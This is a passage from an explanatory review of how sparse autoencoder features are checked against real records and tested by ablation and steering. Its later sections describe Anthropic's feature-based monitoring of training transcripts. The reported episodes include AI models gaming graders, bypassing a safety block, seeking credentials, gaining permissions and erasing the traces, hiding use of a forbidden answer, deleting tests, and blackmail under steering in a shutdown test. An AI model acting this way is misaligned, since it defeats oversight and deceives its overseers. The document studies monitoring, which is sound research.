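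Some of the matches may also be due to chance. A feature that fires only once has a precision of either 0% or 100%, so if the agent uses the buckets about equally, about a quarter of such features will qualify for any given bucket by chance. Tan and colleagues don't mention requiring a minimum number of firings or using separate data to choose the features. They also trained the SAE partly to predict the agent's choices, which directly favored features that match the buckets.

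The game also tracks which rule is in force, which is a more interesting event than the choice of bucket, but Tan and colleagues didn't score features against it. They did find individual features that fit the agent's strategy. One fires at the start of a game when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. The game accepts this move about half the time, as we would expect of a first guess. But this evidence comes from the feature's 64 strongest firings, which may not be typical of the rest.

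### Robot successes and failures

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They ran 50 simulated attempts at each of ten household tasks, and the simulator recorded whether each attempt succeeded within the time limit. About 52% did. Their SAE had 2,048 features.

For each feature, they took the 30 attempts in which it was strongest and counted how many had succeeded. The count was 1 for feature 480 and 28 for feature 1578. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance. If about half of all attempts fail, a search through 2,048 features unrelated to success would find one with at least 29 failures in 30 less than once in 10,000 searches.

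Task difficulty could explain much of it, though. OpenVLA succeeded at putting two moka pots on a stove in only 12% of attempts, and at putting a book in a caddy in 80%. For three of the five features most associated with failure, the 30 attempts in which the feature was most active all came from the moka pot task. A feature that simply recognised that task would show about 88% failures, and each of these three showed 97%, or 29 of 30. A random draw of 30 of that task's 50 attempts has a 3% chance of including at most one success, so among 100 features that respond to the task, about three would show at least 29 failures by luck. Rogers and colleagues also seem to have ranked the features on more than the 95 attempts they held out for testing, because some of the ranked features were active in over 300 attempts.

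Shuffling outcomes across all 500 attempts would not reveal the problem, because it would also break the link between task and failure. Shuffling only within each task would be better. Feature 480 is more convincing than those three because the attempts that activated it most strongly came from four tasks, but its meaning seems to vary. In two tasks it accompanied a stalled approach to a moka pot, and in another it accompanied the robot holding a mug near an open microwave.

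Rogers and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on all the features together to predict failure while an attempt was still in progress. On held-out attempts, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for a classifier that used the raw activations. The SAE therefore kept the information about failure but barely improved the prediction.

A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover, so the researchers also recorded when recovery became impossible. They restored the simulator to various points in each failed attempt and let the model continue four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the earliest one after which no continuation succeeded. At the most sensitive setting, the classifier raised an alarm before this point in 88% of failed attempts, but it also raised one in 64% of successful attempts. At the strictest setting, the figures were 33% and 14%. This record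 can be wrong, because a robot with a 25% chance of recovering from a given state would still fail all four continuations 32% of the time.

Finally, a model that reads images and text described what happened when each feature rose. Another model then used each description to judge whether the feature was active in new video clips. The average AUROC was 0.76 with the right descriptions and 0.58 with descriptions from other features. This control exposes descriptions that are accurate but not specific. For example, one feature's description, about placing a book in the caddy, scored 0.97, but another feature's description scored 0.92 on the same clips.

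### Protein annotations

Jedryszek and Crook compared features of the protein model Boltz-1 with biologists' records of what the parts of proteins do. For each known concept, they took the best-matching feature in each of 21 layers. The average F1 was 0.84 for the identity of an amino acid, 0.67 for local structure, and 0.21 for functions listed in SwissProt, a curated database.

They also used SwissProt to check labels that a language model had written for 17 features. A label such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues" makes two claims. One is about which amino acids the feature fires on, and the other is about their context, in this case that they bind zinc. Checking the second claim requires a suitable comparison, because a few amino acids, mainly cysteine and histidine, do most of the zinc binding. Suppose 1% of all positions in a set of proteins bind zinc, but 20% of cysteines do.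 A feature that fires on every cysteine would find zinc sites 20 times as often as chance, though it ignores zinc altogether. Jedryszek and Crook therefore calculated

enrichment = (share of the feature's firings on an amino acid that have the annotation) ÷ (share of all occurrences of that amino acid that have it)

For the feature that fires on every cysteine, this gives 1, meaning no enrichment.

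The record supported all the claims about amino acids but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context. Ten of the features fired on a small share of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid, and the record supported the context in nine of their labels. The other six fired at least weakly on most occurrences of their amino acid, and the record supported the context for only two. For these features, the explainer had apparently seen a context in the strongest examples that didn't define the feature. The record also supported the label of a feature that had narrowly failed the intruder test, because its firings on histidine and cysteine did coincide with zinc sites.

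The most precise match was a feature for the amino acid sequence histidine, arginine, aspartate, which occurs in many kinases, a class of enzymes. In proteins that contain the sequence, the feature fired only on that histidine. It did so in nine of the 23 cases in the data, a recall of 39%.

The record wasn't fully independent of the labels, because the model that wrote them could see some SwissProt annotations near each example. Jedryszek and Crook repeated the checks without the proteins the model had seen, and no verdict changed. When they excluded more proteins, two features became untestable and a third feature no longer passed. A correct firing can also count as a false alarm if nobody has yet annotated the site in SwissProt.

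### Storms

GraphCast is a weather model from Google DeepMind that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Internally, it represents the globe as 40,962 points and computes 512 numbers for each point at each layer. An SAE feature therefore has a strength at every point on the globe, much as a language model's feature has one at every token.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, compared GraphCast's features with maps on which volunteers and other contributors had marked extreme weather from 2019 to 2021. Points without a tropical cyclone outnumbered points with one by about 10,000 to 1. The best single feature reached an F1 of 0.48 for cyclones, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single neuron reached 0.30, so the SAE had less to add. For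 blocking events, in which a weather pattern stalls for days, no feature in any of their SAEs scored above 0.1.

MacMillan and Ouellette also found features that follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast never receives as input. They say they show only a correlation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sea ice grows and shrinks every year, so any feature with a yearly cycle will correlate with it. An SAE trained on a GraphCast with random weights also had features with yearly cycles. Testing whether the features follow differences in sea ice from one year to the next would be more informative.

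Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, used IBTrACS, an international archive of storm tracks. For 205 cyclones in 2018 and 2019, they marked the area around each centre where winds reached 34 knots, every six hours. They then measured the overlap between the area A where a feature fired and the area M that the storms covered:

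F1 = 2 × (area in both A and M) ÷ (area of A + area of M)

The best of 4,096 features had a median F1 of 0.512 over 2,115 six-hourly maps, and the next best had 0.203. During Hurricane Dorian, the best feature's F1 reached 0.846 when the storm was strong. It was low early on, when the feature responded only weakly, and again as the storm faded.

An F1 near 0.5 can come from a feature that covers the whole storm plus a surrounding area twice its size, or from one that covers only a third of the storm and nothing else. The first would be a good storm detector with blurred edges. Liu and colleagues also used only maps that contained a storm. That excluded about 800 of the 2,920 six-hourly maps in two years, so any false alarms on those maps didn't lower the score.

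Liu and colleagues chose the best feature and measured it on the same storms. That probably matters less than in the example of the 20 attempts, because the record is long and the feature has a large lead over the second. The choice of SAE matters more. Four more SAEs, trained with other random seeds, also had a leading cyclone feature, but the median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across all five. Liu and colleagues describe the best of the five in most detail.

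In the later layers, the leading features matched the storm's position six hours later more closely than its current position. This makes sense for a model that predicts the weather six hours ahead, but comparing the features only with the current map would underrate them. Comparing a language model's features with a record of events takes similar care if a feature fires just before an event, as the one that fired on "trade" and promoted "war" did.

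### Supervised dictionaries

The studies above compare features with events in the world. Makelov and colleagues instead compare them with a supervised dictionary, a set of features they built using known facts about each input. This dictionary approximates the true features for one narrow task.

The task is the one about names from *From Correlation to Cause*. GPT-2 reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three facts describe each sentence: who receives the book, who gives it, and which of them the sentence names first. To find the vector for "the receiver is Mary", Makelov and colleagues average the network's activations over all sentences in which Mary is the receiver, then subtract the average over all sentences:

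u(receiver = Mary) = average activation when the receiver is Mary − average activation

If the averages are (5, 1) and (2, 1), the vector is their difference, (3, 0). The researchers rebuild the activation for any sentence by adding three such vectors to the overall average. To change the receiver from John to Mary inside the network, they subtract the vector for John and add the one for Mary.

In the 2024 version of the paper, this edit led GPT-2 to the same next word as directly swapping the activations more than 80% of the time, at every location tested in the relevant parts of the network. This is good evidence that the vectors capture what the network uses, and it gives a standard for judging SAEs. Makelov and colleagues edited the activations by removing one SAE feature and adding another, choosing the pair that worked best for each sentence, so they didn't penalise the SAE for dividing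 up the task differently.

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues concluded that SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. In the 2025 version of their paper, they also tried newer types of SAE. Top-k SAEs in particular came close to the supervised dictionary, while the older type remained markedly worse. However, these SAEs had trained only on sentences from the task. SAEs of the older type did even worse when trained on general text, which is closer to how people normally use SAEs.

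They also found one way an SAE can miss a concept that the network uses. In one part of GPT-2, the names of the receiver and the giver both affect the answer, but the vectors for the receiver are slightly larger. Over a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned features for many receivers and few givers. When the researchers shrank the receiver vectors, the SAEs learned more features for givers.

Building a supervised dictionary takes prior knowledge of how the model solves the task, which other researchers had already worked out for GPT-2 on this task. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated part of the work. Venhoff's method, which is unrelated to Han and colleagues' label-writing system of the same name, changes one fact in a sentence, estimates which connections in the network carry the change, and builds the dictionary there. On a second task, continuing a repeated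 pattern, the supervised dictionaries made over 80% of edits correctly in three models. With two changes per edit in Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with about 65,000 features made 25% of edits correctly, and one with about 16,000 made 5%. With 16 changes, the SAEs reached 40% to 50%.

The comparison puts the SAEs at a disadvantage. The supervised dictionary was built from 10,000 sentences from the same task used to test it, while the SAEs had to represent all kinds of text. Venhoff and colleagues also applied SAEs trained on a layer's combined activations to the outputs of individual components, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat. Both papers use sentences made from templates and facts that people chose in advance, so a useful feature outside those facts could score badly.

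### Right direction, wrong firings

A supervised dictionary gives each feature's direction and the inputs on which it should be active, while an event record can be used to check only when a feature fires. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a theoretical paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, shows that recovering a true feature's direction and recovering its firing pattern are separate results, and that in general neither guarantees the other.

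A feature can fire on exactly the right messages and still have the wrong direction. Suppose a network represents "this message is a duplicate" by pointing east and "the sender is annoyed" by pointing north, and in the training text the two always occur together with equal strength. An SAE can rebuild both with one feature that points north-east. That feature fires on every duplicate and nowhere else, so its precision and recall are perfect, but its direction is 45 degrees off. Steering the network with it would also add the representation of an annoyed sender.

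A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. The "starts with S" feature that Chanin and colleagues studied had roughly the right direction but did not activate on "short". The same failure can occur when two concepts share one number and cancel, as in the superposition example. Even an SAE that has learned both directions exactly can then activate neither feature when both concepts are present.

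According to the paper, good reconstruction and recovery of the true features coincide under particular conditions. One is that a single true feature dominates the inputs on which the SAE's feature fires. If duplicates usually occurred without annoyance, for example, training would tend to push the SAE towards the eastward direction. Another is that all the directions are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Outside such conditions, training can favour directions that help reconstruction but don't match any true feature, even with unlimited data. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also derives conditions under which an SAE provably recovers the true features. These involve the number of features, their sparsity and the SAE's activation function.

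The paper also identifies a limit in the encoder. An ordinary SAE encoder fires a feature when one weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so a single flat boundary in activation space separates firing from not firing. If no flat boundary separates the activations that contain a concept from those that don't, the feature can't fire correctly, whatever its direction.

Korznikov and colleagues' planted-feature test scored only the features' directions, so some of the features it counted as missed may have fired at the right times. A good match between a feature's firing and an event record supports using the feature as a detector, but not for steering.

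### When the record rests on judgement

All the records discussed so far rest on something others can check, even if a convention such as the 34-knot limit sets the boundary. Nobody has a comparable record for deception, because deciding whether a message is deceptive requires judging what the writer believed and intended.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are deceptive. Readers flag 80 of them, but they also flag 99 (1%) of the honest messages because these use phrases such as "trust me". A record of their flags therefore lists 179 messages. We could compare this record with two features, one that fires on exactly the 100 deceptive messages and one that fires on whatever made the readers suspicious.

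| Feature | Firings | Firings in the record | Measured precision | Measured recall | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects deception perfectly | 100 | 80 | 80% | 45% | 100% |
| Detects what made readers suspicious | 179 | 179 | 100% | 100% | 45% |

The worse feature gets a perfect score. Having more people read the messages would reduce random errors, but not errors caused by everyone reacting to the same phrases. Holding out data and shuffling labels would not help either, because the held-out data contains the same mistakes.

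Researchers can narrow a concept such as deception until they can check it. In Diplomacy, the negotiation game that Yan and colleagues studied, a log shows when a player promises not to attack and then attacks, but not whether the player meant to keep the promise when making it. In an experiment, researchers can give a model a fact and record when it states the opposite, but a feature that fires on every such false statement might still miss misleading omissions.

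In the studies with records, features matched sharply defined events, such as an amino acid or a cyclone, much better than looser ones, such as a protein's function or a blocking event. This suggests that a feature for deception would match its event less well than a feature for a storm. But vague or incomplete records also lower a good feature's score, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the features.

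Absorption makes the lack of an independent record a bigger problem. The forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) gives a feature that appears to track deception as its example of where absorption is especially problematic. When Chanin and colleagues studied first-letter features, they could list every word beginning with S and find the ones the feature missed. There is no such list for deception that would show whether another feature has taken over one kind of it.

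## Testing whether a feature helps explain a model's behaviour

Researchers also change a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes, because a feature can closely match an event record without influencing what the model does.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

Ablation removes a feature from the activations. If the activations on a token are x, and the feature has direction d and strength f there, the network continues from

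x′ = x − f d

Steering pushes the activations along the feature's direction. Researchers either add the same amount s on every token,

x′ = x + s d

or hold the feature at a chosen strength v, which they call clamping:

x′ = x + (v − f) d

Suppose x is (4, 6), d is (0.6, 0.8) and f is 5. Ablation gives (1, 2), and clamping the feature at 10 gives (7, 10). A negative s moves the activations in the direction opposite to d. Unlike ablation, it does this even on tokens where the feature is inactive, which may produce activations that never occur in ordinary text.

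Gradient attribution, introduced earlier for ranking features, estimates the effect of ablation with little compute, so it can quickly shortlist features for these tests.

Ablation on the original input comes closest to testing whether a feature contributed to something the model did, but it can miss a real contribution. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever either of two features fires. On a prompt where both fire, removing only one doesn't stop the refusal. Attribution can miss effects too. If an output rises with a feature's strength up to 1 and then stays level, a feature at strength 5 has a gradient of zero, but removing it would return the output to its value at strength 0.

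Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the feature normally does so. Suppose the log-odds that a model takes some action are −4 + 0.5 × the feature's strength, and the strength never exceeds 2 in ordinary use. The feature then raises the chance of the action from 1.8% to at most 4.7%. Clamping it at 10 would raise the chance to 73%, a large effect, but the feature would still explain very little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Steering results are therefore much easier to interpret if researchers also report the feature's normal range and the effect of pushing equally hard in random directions.

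An average can also hide opposite effects in different transcripts. Suppose steering a feature raises the rate of an action by 40 percentage points in 30 transcripts and lowers it by 10 points in 70 others. The average effect is a rise of 5 points, though steering lowers the rate in most transcripts. A narrow confidence interval around the average wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only how precisely we know the average.

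### Features that track a rule without affecting it

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tested features in networks where they knew what the network had to keep track of. They trained small networks on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. Each network had two layers and 128 activations per token, and more than 99% of the text it produced followed the rules of its language. The SAEs had up to 1,024 features and took the output of the first layer as input.

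In the arithmetic language, each operator comes before the one, two or three expressions it applies to, so a reader can always count how many expressions are still missing. For example, if an operator that takes two expressions is followed by a single digit, one expression is missing. Menon and colleagues found a feature that fired exactly when one expression was missing. If the network used this feature to decide when to stop, setting the feature to a high value should make the network stop after one more expression, even when several were missing.

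Researchers clamped one feature at its highest observed value, at zero, and at the negative of its highest value. Their four example sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network produced the required number under every setting. In the English network, they clamped a feature that fired only on adjectives at evenly spaced values across its range. This barely changed the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the output, or the share of sentences that were grammatical.

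The arithmetic network must keep some kind of count, since it finishes its expressions correctly. The feature tracks part of that count, but the later layer seems to get the count from somewhere else. Other features may carry the same information, in which case clamping one at a time would show no effect, as with the two refusal features.

Menon and colleagues ran the network on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so a poor reconstruction alone could have changed some behaviour. This was not a problem for arithmetic, where about 99.9% of outputs stayed valid with the best SAE settings. Only about half did for the bracket language, so an experiment on it would have needed a comparison with the unedited reconstruction.

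These networks were tiny and the SAEs dated from 2024, but the GPT-2 and Gemma studies described earlier also found that features can match a concept without affecting the output. Some matching features, such as the one for code errors, do affect it. Menon and colleagues suggested adding a term to the training objective that rewards features for having effects. In their artificial languages, this often produced features that were interpretable and influential, though they describe it as a proof of concept.

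### Similar examples, different effects

Two features can look the same on a dashboard even when only one affects the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that fired on "green" in a model asked for the colour of grass. They had similar top-activating examples and promoted similar tokens. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

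To find out why, the researchers looked at the later features that each feature feeds into, ranked by the strength of the connection and how often the two fire together. The feature that had no effect fed mostly into features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When they asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from the code for green to that for blue. Whether a feature affects the output thus depends on the prompt, so a null result on one prompt doesn't show that the feature does nothing.

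They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one with the effect. The score was

normalised rank = (predicted rank of the right feature − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

so a perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5.

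| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The examples and promoted tokens on a typical dashboard did barely better than guessing. The later features helped, but with only ten groups, how much is very uncertain. If Claude's ranking of a group hardly changed between repeats, each score would have a standard error of about 0.12. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that links features in different layers, so the figures may not apply exactly to SAEs. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

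The same post describes several features related to desperation. The researchers tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant about to be shut down has a chance to blackmail someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the features led it to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. That feature fed into features about acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it. The experiment shows that strengthening the feature can cause blackmail. Because Haiku normally refuses, it can't show that the feature is behind blackmail that happens without steering.

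### How Anthropic flagged transcripts for review

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes how researchers used SAE features to look for misbehaviour. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking ability. The researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network, using a version of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They studied several early versions, and Anthropic believes that overly aggressive actions are much rarer and less severe in the final one.

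The monitoring worked as follows:

1. List concepts of concern, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).
2. Automatically build pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, and use them to find SAE features that match it. Add notable features that researchers come across while reading individual transcripts.
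3. Regularly sample transcripts from post-training and record each feature's highest strength in each one.
4. Flag a transcript if that strength is in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a reference collection of transcripts.
5. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, and discard those where the feature fired for an uninteresting reason, such as when the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it.
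6. Filter the rest for concerning behaviour and read the worst clusters by hand.

A flag means that a feature was unusually strong, and any given feature will be that strong in about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If a monitor used 50 unrelated features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A transcript ten times as long also has about ten times as many chances to exceed the threshold, which would raise its flag rate from 1% to nearly 10% if the chances were independent. Comparing transcripts of similar length would avoid this.

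Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts involve concealment, and a concealment feature flags 80 of them along with 1% of the rest. Only 7% of the 1,079 flagged transcripts involve concealment. If the clustering step removes nine tenths of the false alarms and none of the real cases, that share rises to 44%. The feature alone cuts the number of transcripts to read by a factor of about 90, but a reviewer still has to decide what happened from what the model did.

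The high threshold helps because labels usually fit a feature's strongest firings best, but it also means that reviewers never see misbehaviour on which the chosen features fire weakly or not at all. Anthropic reports neither precision nor recall for the features, so we can't tell how much misbehaviour the monitoring missed. For each feature, it shows top-activating examples and promoted tokens. In an Anthropic experiment a month later, these two kinds of evidence barely helped Claude predict steering effects.

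The researchers sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor revealed, but they never used feature strengths directly as a training signal. This was a sensible precaution because training a model to keep a feature inactive could teach it to behave the same way without activating that feature.

### Which features fired in which episodes

The table lists eight of the episodes. The top three came from monitoring training transcripts, the next four from Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's tool for software work, and the last from training.

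| What the model did | Labelled features active at the time |
|---|---|
| Searched for files showing how its task would be scored | Strategic manipulation |
| Ran commands by a route outside the tools provided | Snooping and stealthy investigation; security bypass |
| Emptied files because it had no tool to delete them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |
| Searched for login credentials it didn't have | Security risks and data leaks; unsafe and risky code; persisting after failure |
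| Planned a way around a safety block | Policy violation; evasion; secrecy |
| Gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the traces | Backdoors and malware; strategic manipulation; concealed or deceptive actions |
| Saw a forbidden answer by accident and submitted it without disclosing this | Cheating; privileged information; avoiding suspicion |
| Deleted a test file after an instruction not to modify tests | Self-aware rule breaking |

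Some of the actions were less serious than their labels suggest. The model that emptied the files had no deletion tool because of a bug in the training scenario, and its solution was valid. Anthropic was still concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction, when it seemed to represent doing so as wrong, might encourage other kinds of disobedience.

The researchers also used an activation verbaliser, a model that reads the activations on one token and describes them in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how to train one. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, a second model turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and Anthropic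 warns that a verbaliser can invent details.

The verbaliser sometimes changed how the researchers interpreted the features. When the model planned its way around the safety block, features for secrecy and evasion fired although the text mentioned neither, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model getting around a check but didn't show that it thought this was wrong. The block also caught the workaround, and the model then wrote a harmless version.

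In the case of the forbidden answer, no concerning features fired when the model wrote the search that was too broad, so the researchers took this as an accident. Features for cheating and privileged information became strong once the answer appeared. The model then deliberately widened the margin of error around its answer to make it look less suspicious. The inference that the search was accidental depends on the features' recall, because a feature that often misses deliberate rule breaking could fail to fire here even if the search was deliberate.

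### From a concealment feature to concealment

Suppose a feature labelled "concealment" fires while a model is deleting a file. To conclude that the model was concealing something, we have to assume that the label is accurate at that activation strength and that the feature represents the model's own action, not just something in the text. To say that concealment explains the deletion, we also have to assume that the feature contributed to it.

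A feature labelled "concealment" might fire on any clean-up, including the deletion of temporary files that a careful programmer would remove. In the case of the removed traces, the model had written a comment saying that the clean-up would keep later file comparisons tidy, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. To test the label, we would need to know how often the feature fires on routine clean-ups, and the published evidence doesn't include that figure. The cheating features did not fire before the forbidden answer appeared, which is some evidence that they don't fire on all database work.

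The feature may also be responding to text about concealment. A model writing code that resembles malware might activate a malware feature just as it would when reading the same code in a textbook. The clustering step deals with obvious cases, such as fiction and documents about the concept. The safety-block episode also helps rule out this explanation because its text didn't refer to concealment, whereas in the removed-traces episode the model itself used the word "sneaky".

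Even when the feature isn't responding to particular words, it may represent how the action would look to someone else. Similarly, Anthropic says its emotion probes, which are classifiers for emotion concepts, respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user and fictional people. One way to test this would be to give the model explicit permission to take the same steps. If the concealment feature fired just as strongly, it would be tracking the kind of action and not an intention to hide it. The published analysis doesn't include this comparison.

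Striking cases may not be typical. Anthropic describes its monitoring examples as a few of many, and chose them because they were notable. Researchers also choose which features to show. If 100 features fire on each of 1,000 tokens, there are 100,000 firings to choose from, and it would be easy to find a handful that fit a story of deception. We would need to know how often the same features reach the same strength in innocent transcripts, and how many cover-ups happen without them.

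The researchers compared simulated safety tests with ordinary use for awareness of being evaluated, using the verbaliser instead of SAE features. They found some form of evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns in the simulated tests. In 465 ordinary Claude Code transcripts, they found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. They caution that real but high-stakes situations might produce more false positives. A similar comparison for "concealment" or "strategic manipulation" would make the episodes much stronger evidence.

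Agreement between the verbaliser and SAE features is helpful, but the two methods aren't independent, because both read the network's activations. If suspicious-looking code produces the same activations regardless of who wrote it or why, both methods will indicate wrongdoing even when there was none. The methods can also disagree. When the model deleted the test file, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect their SAE was too small to learn one. They did not test whether the apparent awareness affected what the model did.

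The best evidence of concealment in the forbidden-answer episode is the model's written reasoning, which includes the aim of making its margin of error look "tight but not implausibly tight". Together with the undisclosed use of the answer, that reasoning would support the charge without any features. The features also show that the change came after the accident, and they might have drawn attention to the transcript in the first place.

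### What steering revealed about destructive actions

To study causes, Anthropic took real Claude Code transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the action, had the model continue from that point many times, and counted how often it did something destructive. They then repeated this while steering the model.

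They tried a large set of directions, including SAE features that they expected to matter. They also tried emotion vectors, which they made by comparing activations on stories about characters feeling different emotions, and persona vectors, which represent traits such as caution. Three groups had reliable effects:

- Positive, calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions.
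- Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, made it deliberate more and take fewer.
- Traits related to rigour, such as "perfectionist" and "analytical", also made it deliberate more and take fewer.

All three groups consist of emotion or persona vectors, although the panel also contained SAE features with relevant labels. The emotion results were unexpected given the labels, since the "peaceful" vector makes a model more destructive. The researchers suggest that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and think.

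Activations measured without steering agree with the steering results, so the explanation doesn't depend on steering alone. On average, positive emotion vectors were stronger before a destructive action than before a similar point at which the model stopped to think, while negative emotion and rigour vectors were weaker. Because these are averages over transcripts, individual destructive actions could still have other causes.

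To study evaluation awareness, the researchers used random vectors as a control. Suppressing vectors related to evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated tests, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Random vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, which makes it less likely that the increase came simply from disturbing the network. Even with steering, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

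The researchers found it difficult to link changes during post-training to particular features, partly because a feature's effects often changed as training went on. A steering result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next. Some of the misbehaviour had a simpler explanation in training examples that had directly rewarded it, which the researchers found by searching the data for phrases or commands typical of the behaviour.

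### Features that can both prompt and prevent an action

Steering with features for forbidden or harmful actions, which Anthropic calls "transgressive action" features, also had unexpected effects. In the transcript where the model searched for credentials, strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made it search less, often because it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Steering the feature in the negative direction also reduced the searching, but instead of refusing, the model did the task in an ordinary way without considering the search.

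In some other transcripts, moderate steering increased the unwanted action, but stronger steering led to refusals, even at strengths well below those that made the model's text incoherent. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the action and the idea that it is bad, so weak steering makes the idea of the action more available, while strong steering triggers refusal.

The invented figures below show how these two effects can combine.

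| Steering | Considers the action | Refuses after considering it | Takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| None | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Moderately positive | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Strongly positive | 95% | 90% | 10% |

If strong pushes in both directions reduce an action by similar amounts, testing only the positive push would suggest that the feature prevents the action, and testing only the negative push would suggest that it causes it. Subtracting the negative result from the positive one gives about zero. The researchers used this subtraction to report the effects of emotion and persona vectors, so it could have hidden the effect of any vector that reduced the action in both directions. Testing several strengths in both directions, and counting refusals separately, avoids the problem.

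To support their explanation, the researchers compared the "unsafe and risky code" feature with their emotion vectors. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But those three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The pattern across all ten is suggestive, but the change from searching to refusing is much better evidence.

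The double effect matters when interpreting features as motives. A strong "policy violation" feature might push the model towards the violation, or it might be part of what normally prevents it. The label would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Removing the feature to make a model safer could therefore remove some of the model's reluctance to violate the policy.

The credential search is the only episode in the table for which Anthropic reports how steering a named SAE feature changed the behaviour. The effect of steering the feature negatively suggests that it helped cause the search, though ablating it only where it fired would be a cleaner test. For the secrecy, concealment and strategic manipulation features, the evidence is that they fired at relevant moments.

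### The state of these tools in late 2026

By December 2026, Anthropic was relying less on reading individual features. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks fully and towards safety work likely to help immediately or within 18 months. Translating activations into text, as the verbaliser does, has proved more tractable than fully explaining a network's mechanisms, and the company now runs monitors based on it in production. The team judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

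Lindsey also explains why demand for them is growing. Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models reveal less of this in writing. The November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

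This makes internal monitoring more valuable but also harder to check. In the forbidden-answer episode, readers could compare the features with a written admission. If a future model does the same thing without admitting it in writing, a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" may be most of the evidence, and how often it activates on innocent transcripts will matter much more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers still have a poor understanding of their effectiveness and limits.

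## Whether labelled features help people recognise behaviour

An accurate label can still fail to help the person reading it. Yan and colleagues tested this with their Diplomacy transcripts. They asked experts whether feature-based descriptions seemed helpful, then measured whether the descriptions made language models and people better at recognising how the player had changed during training.

### From transcripts to hypotheses

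The transcripts come from two training runs, and the player improved in only one of them. Each run had 25 steps of 128 games, so there are 6,400 transcripts. The player earned a point for each supply centre (a territory that supports an army or fleet) it gained, and lost a point for each one it lost. It also earned 0.02 points for every message it sent in the phases when players plan their moves.

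Most of the analysis used 900 transcripts from the successful run, in these steps:

1. Feed each transcript, about 50,000 tokens long, to Gemma in overlapping spans of 1,024 tokens, and record the features that fire on the player's own words.
2. Reduce each feature's activity in a transcript to one number, which can be whether it fired at all, or its highest, average or total strength.
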